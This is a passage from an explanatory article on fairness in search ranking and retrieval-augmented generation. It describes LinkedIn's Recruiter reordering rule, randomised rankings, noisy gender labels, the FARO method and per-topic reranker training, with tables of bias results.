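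They also measured how the minimums affected the rankings. One test ranked people from least to most likely to reoffend, as predicted by COMPAS, a US risk tool. With p at 0.5, the share of African Americans in the top 1,000 rose from 25% to 46%, and nDCG fell only to 0.986. But the person treated worst relative to lower-scoring people now ranked above them dropped 319 places. In a ranking of 1,500 students by test score, nDCG was 0.9996 and the equivalent drop was 365 places. nDCG barely reflects such drops because it is an average that gives most of its weight to the top of the list.

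### The method LinkedIn deployed

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a simpler rule that LinkedIn uses in Recruiter, its search tool for employers. At each place in the ranking, the program multiplies each group's target share by the place's position. It rounds the result down to get the minimum number of candidates the group should have by that point, and up to get the maximum. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, its best remaining candidate comes next. If not, the place goes to the best remaining candidate from any group still under its maximum.

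With a target of half women, Adam takes first place. The top two must include at least one woman, so Carol is second. Brian is third because he has the higher score of the two candidates available, and Emma then has to come fourth. This produces the alternating order, with a loss of 0.06%.

Both this rule and FA\*IR use only the relative order of candidates, so they also work with a listwise ranker that returns no scores. The LinkedIn rule can fail when there are four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, because two groups' minimums can each require a candidate at the same position. Geyik and colleagues give a slower variant that always meets the minimums.

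In 2018, LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of Recruiter users, half of whom got reordered results. The share of searches in which both genders met their minimum at every depth rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100, the under-represented gender's typical share rose from about 77% of its target to 99%. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and candidates accepted changed by no more than about 1%, and neither change was statistically significant. LinkedIn then extended the method to all Recruiter users.

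This is strong evidence that reordering can work at scale without driving customers away. It is weaker evidence that women benefited, because the total message counts don't show how many went to women.

The target also limits what the method can correct. For each search, LinkedIn sets the target to the gender split among people who match the recruiter's criteria. If a recruiter requires ten years of unbroken employment and this excludes more women than men, the target for women falls.

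### Randomised rankings

Singh and Joachims randomise rankings to equalise exposure between groups. *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure* (Diaz, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to individual items and proposes that equally relevant items should get equal exposure on average over repeated searches. A system can achieve this by shuffling those items. If an employer treated the six applicants as tied, shuffling would give each an expected exposure of 0.55, compared with 1.00 for Adam and 0.36 for Fiona in the fixed list.

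When scores differ, the system can draw candidates one at a time, with better odds for those with higher scores. Suppose the scores are rescaled so that Adam has 1 and Fiona has 0, and each person's chance of being drawn next is proportional to e raised to their score. A woman then comes first in 41% of lists, instead of never. More randomness spreads exposure more evenly but gives less of it to the most relevant items, as Diaz and colleagues found in experiments.

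Randomising the order of results suits searches that many people repeat. It does less for an applicant whose résumé only one recruiter will see, since the order is drawn only once. It also leaves a group at a disadvantage if the model scores the whole group too low.

### Missing and mistaken labels

Enforcing minimum shares, unlike shuffling ties, requires knowing each candidate's gender, and employers often lack this information, as the pymetrics records showed. The law may also restrict collecting such data or using it to rank candidates.

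Guessing the labels from names introduces errors that don't show up in the fairness score. Suppose software labels David as a woman. The LinkedIn rule would then return Adam, Carol, Brian, David, Emma, Fiona. According to the labels, two of the top four are women, but only Carol is, and Emma loses the top-four place she would have gained with correct labels. Researchers study unreliable labels as a separate problem, for example in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022).

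### From the list to the answer

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, give the example of a RAG system that uses only two documents to answer a question about running shoes. If documents about four companies are equally relevant and the system always uses the same two, the other two companies will probably never appear in an answer.

"Towards Fair RAG" tested randomised ranking in twelve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems on seven tasks. It counted a document as deserving exposure if adding it to the prompt improved the model's answer. Fairer rankings often preserved the quality of the answers and sometimes improved it, and the systems spread their citations more evenly over the sources. But this is fairness between individual documents, so if the useful documents are mostly about men, the method can treat every document fairly and still produce answers mostly about men.

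Tikoo (2026), in *Towards FairRAG*, tested this difference directly, using 4,800 Wikipedia biographies from the TREC data, half of them of women. GPT-4o mini received five biographies and had to name influential people in a field, citing a source for each. The study compared four ways of choosing and ordering the five:

- Standard retrieval ranks by similarity to the question.
- The randomised ranker follows Kim and Diaz.
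- Forced exposure aims to take about half of the biographies from each gender.
- Exposure tracking draws at random but adjusts the odds whenever women's share of exposure moves away from 50%.

| Ranker | Women's share of exposure | Women's share of cited sources | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.5% | 13.4% | 86.5% |
| Randomised | 9.4% | 11.0% | 77.9% |
| Forced exposure | 29.2% | 35.1% | 87.5% |
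| Exposure tracking | 52.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% |

Randomising alone didn't help women, because it kept the score differences that had put them low in the ranking. The two rankers that used gender did help, and the answers broadly followed the lists. Exposure tracking brought the list close to parity, but the answers then favoured women. Utility, the share of people in the answer with a correct citation to the biographies provided, also fell by about 25 percentage points.

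Tikoo's explanation for the low forced-exposure figure, that women filled the lower of the five places, can't fully explain it. Two women in the last two places would still get 28% of the exposure, but some of these lists gave women none, so the rule failed in some trials. The study is also small, with one model and 80 trials per ranker that share four question wordings. It is better evidence of a difference between randomising and balancing than of any particular percentage.

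### How bias at each position reaches the answer

The usual exposure weights describe people reading down a page, but a language model may give more weight to the last document than to the first. In *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026) measured how much weight four small open models give to each position and used the results to choose documents, a method they call FARO.

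Their gender test has 220 questions on 55 occupations. In one, the model has to pick a philosopher whose work had impact, and the options are Plato and Susanne Langer. Both answers fit, so a model with no gender preference should choose men and women about equally often across the test. The bias score is the share of questions on which the model chooses the woman minus the share on which it chooses the man. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and a refusal counts as 0.

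Zhao and colleagues varied how often each position held a document about a woman, recorded the answers and fitted a linear formula:

answer bias = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ + L

E₁ is the gender bias of the documents in first position, from −1 (always about a man) to 1 (always about a woman), w₁ is the influence of that position, and L is the model's own bias. Suppose the weights for the first two positions are 0.5 and 0.3, and L is −0.1. If the first document is always about a man and the second always about a woman, the predicted bias is −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = −0.3, so the model would choose the man 65% of the time. A list with one man and one woman can therefore still lead to a biased answer.

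With two documents, the formula explained about 99% of the variation in results for all four models, even on gender combinations that weren't used to fit it. With five documents, it still worked well for Llama but explained only 40% of the variation for Gemma. The formula's weights showed that, on the gender questions, Llama relied most on the early documents and Qwen more on the later ones, so the same list could be balanced for one model and biased for the other.

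The bias came mostly from retrieval. Llama's bias score was −0.07 with no documents and −0.80 with one, the same as the retriever's. FARO counteracts this by adding a bonus to documents about the under-represented gender, with a larger bonus at positions that influence the model more. It tries 81 bonus strengths and keeps the most relevant selection whose predicted bias is within 0.1 of zero.

| Model | Bias with two documents, before → after | Relevance kept | Bias with five documents, before → after | Relevance kept |
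|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.80 → 0.02 | 0.89 | −0.66 → −0.13 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.49 → −0.09 | 0.84 | −0.42 → −0.25 | 0.97 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.76 → 0.08 | 0.83 | −0.50 → −0.15 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.76 → −0.02 | 0.83 | −0.48 → −0.09 | 0.95 |

Relevance is 1 for the best possible selection from 20 candidates and 0 for the worst. The actual bias was within the limit in nine of twelve cases, including the tests with three documents. The three misses were all in tests with five documents, where the formula was less accurate.

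These are large reductions, but the gender test fitted the weights and evaluated the result on the same questions, so results on new questions could be worse. The relevance score also doesn't measure whether the answers remained good, because every question had two acceptable answers.

Refusals make some models look fairer than they are. With five documents, Gemma chose the man in about 95% of the questions it answered, compared with 83% for Llama. But Gemma refused 54% of the questions, so before the correction its bias looks milder, at −0.42 compared with Llama's −0.66.

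The limit on bias also applies only to the total over all questions, so opposite biases in different occupations could still cancel out.

### Gaps that cancel across topics

Park and colleagues looked for this kind of cancellation. They used RoMQA, a set of questions with many correct answers, such as "Who died of a stroke? Don't include Canadians." Each test query offers one man and one woman, both correct, along with the options "Both", "Neither" and "Insufficient information to decide". The right reply is always "Both". For each topic, the researchers calculate

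group disparity = share of replies naming only the man − share naming only the woman

Disparities that favour men on some topics and women on others can cancel out when averaged. On questions about actors and filmmakers, Llama-3-8B named only the man 12.5% of the time and only the woman 10.4%, a disparity of +0.021. On Southeast Asia, the disparity was −0.041, in favour of women. The paper illustrates the cancellation with five topics whose disparities average −0.0004, although their average size, ignoring the sign, is 0.0175. Over all nine topics, the signed average is −0.0064 and the average size is 0.0169, so the cancellation is less complete than for those five but still hides most of the disparity.

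A second test used nine TREC topics in the same format. The table shows the disparities in percentage points before and after the correction. A positive number means a disparity in favour of men.

| Topic | RoMQA before | RoMQA after | TREC before | TREC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actors and filmmakers | +2.11 | +1.65 | +3.85 | +0.74 |
| Computer science | −0.72 | +0.43 | +0.02 | −0.05 |
| Former countries | −1.21 | +0.41 | +0.83 | −0.76 |
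| Human rights | −3.56 | +1.04 | −0.73 | −0.75 |
| Literature | +0.24 | +0.10 | −0.31 | −0.29 |
| Medicine | +0.46 | +0.58 | +3.43 | +2.26 |
| Netherlands | +1.94 | −0.51 | −0.49 | +0.18 |
| Sociology | −0.92 | −0.19 | +3.96 | +3.26 |
| Southeast Asia | −4.09 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +0.23 |
| **Average size** | **1.69** | **0.83** | **1.56** | **0.94** |

A gap of a few percentage points can be large compared with how often the system makes this kind of mistake. On the TREC sociology queries, it named only the man in 5.5% of replies and only the woman in 1.5%.

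### Why balancing the documents wasn't enough

If the documents caused these gaps, the system should favour the candidate whose article reaches the top five more often. It did so on only four of the nine RoMQA topics and five of the nine TREC topics, about what chance would produce. On RoMQA, the woman's article was more likely to reach the top five on eight topics, yet the system favoured the man on four. On the TREC queries about former countries, the woman's article was in the top five 92% of the time and the man's 81%, but the answers still slightly favoured men.

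This doesn't contradict the FARO results. Zhao and colleagues drastically changed the gender balance of the documents and made the model choose one person. In Park and colleagues' test, both articles usually reached the model, and the remaining gaps were small. Large imbalances in retrieval can distort answers, but answers may still be unbalanced even when the list is nearly balanced.

Park and colleagues also used LinkedIn's approach to balance the top five documents between men and women. On RoMQA, this increased the average disparity from 0.0169 to 0.0193, possibly because it mostly added articles about people who weren't among the answer options. On TREC, it reduced the disparity from 0.0156 to 0.0112. Before the change, about a third of the top-five articles on TREC had no gender label, and replacing some of these with biographies may simply have given the model more useful information.

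### A separate reranker for each topic

Their own method changes the reranker but takes its training signal from the answers:

1. For each topic, they measure which gender the system favours on validation data.
2. They give the answering model each of the 30 retrieved documents alone and sample five replies.
3. They pair up documents that led it to name one of the candidates. If the topic favours men, the preferred document in a pair is the one that more often produced the woman's name. For example, a document that led to the woman in four of five replies beats one that led to the man every time.
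4. They train the reranker on up to four such pairs per query.

The training uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that one document beats another:

P(preferred document wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Here s₁ is the reranker's score for the preferred document and s₂ is its score for the other. If the preferred document scores one point lower, the probability is 27%, and training raises this probability. An added penalty, called the anchor, grows with the square of each score's distance from its original value, so that the reranker still scores documents by relevance.

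Each topic gets its own LoRA correction, about 0.5% of the reranker's size. The researchers tried up to 16 combinations of learning rate and anchor strength per topic. They kept the combination with the smallest disparity on the validation data, provided that accuracy (the share of "Both" replies) fell by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

The average disparity fell by 51% on RoMQA and 40% on TREC. Overall accuracy rose from 55.1% to 55.2% on RoMQA and from 89.9% to 90.2% on TREC. But the limit didn't hold for every topic in the test data. On RoMQA, accuracy on the Southeast Asia topic fell by 0.9 points.

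Correcting each topic separately seems to be essential. A single reranker trained on all the pairs left the average RoMQA disparity at 0.0175, slightly worse than no correction. Without the anchor, the disparity was 0.0142. Retraining the retriever separately for each topic, using the documents' gender labels, reduced it to 0.0118, so part of the benefit comes from treating topics separately and part from learning from the answers.

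The 51% applies to familiar questions, because the training and test data contain the same 961 RoMQA questions with different people as the options. The TREC result is a harder test because the training pairs came only from RoMQA, but the researchers still used TREC validation data to find each topic's direction and choose the settings. They needed the TREC data because six of the nine topics leaned in opposite directions on the two datasets. They also dropped seven topics whose direction wasn't consistent between the validation and test data, so the method's effect on such topics is unknown.

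With a different reranker or answering model, the reduction was 31% to 33%. Llama-3-70B favoured women on all nine RoMQA topics, including the four on which the 8B model had favoured men. A company that upgraded its answering model without retraining the rerankers could therefore increase the bias towards women on those four topics.
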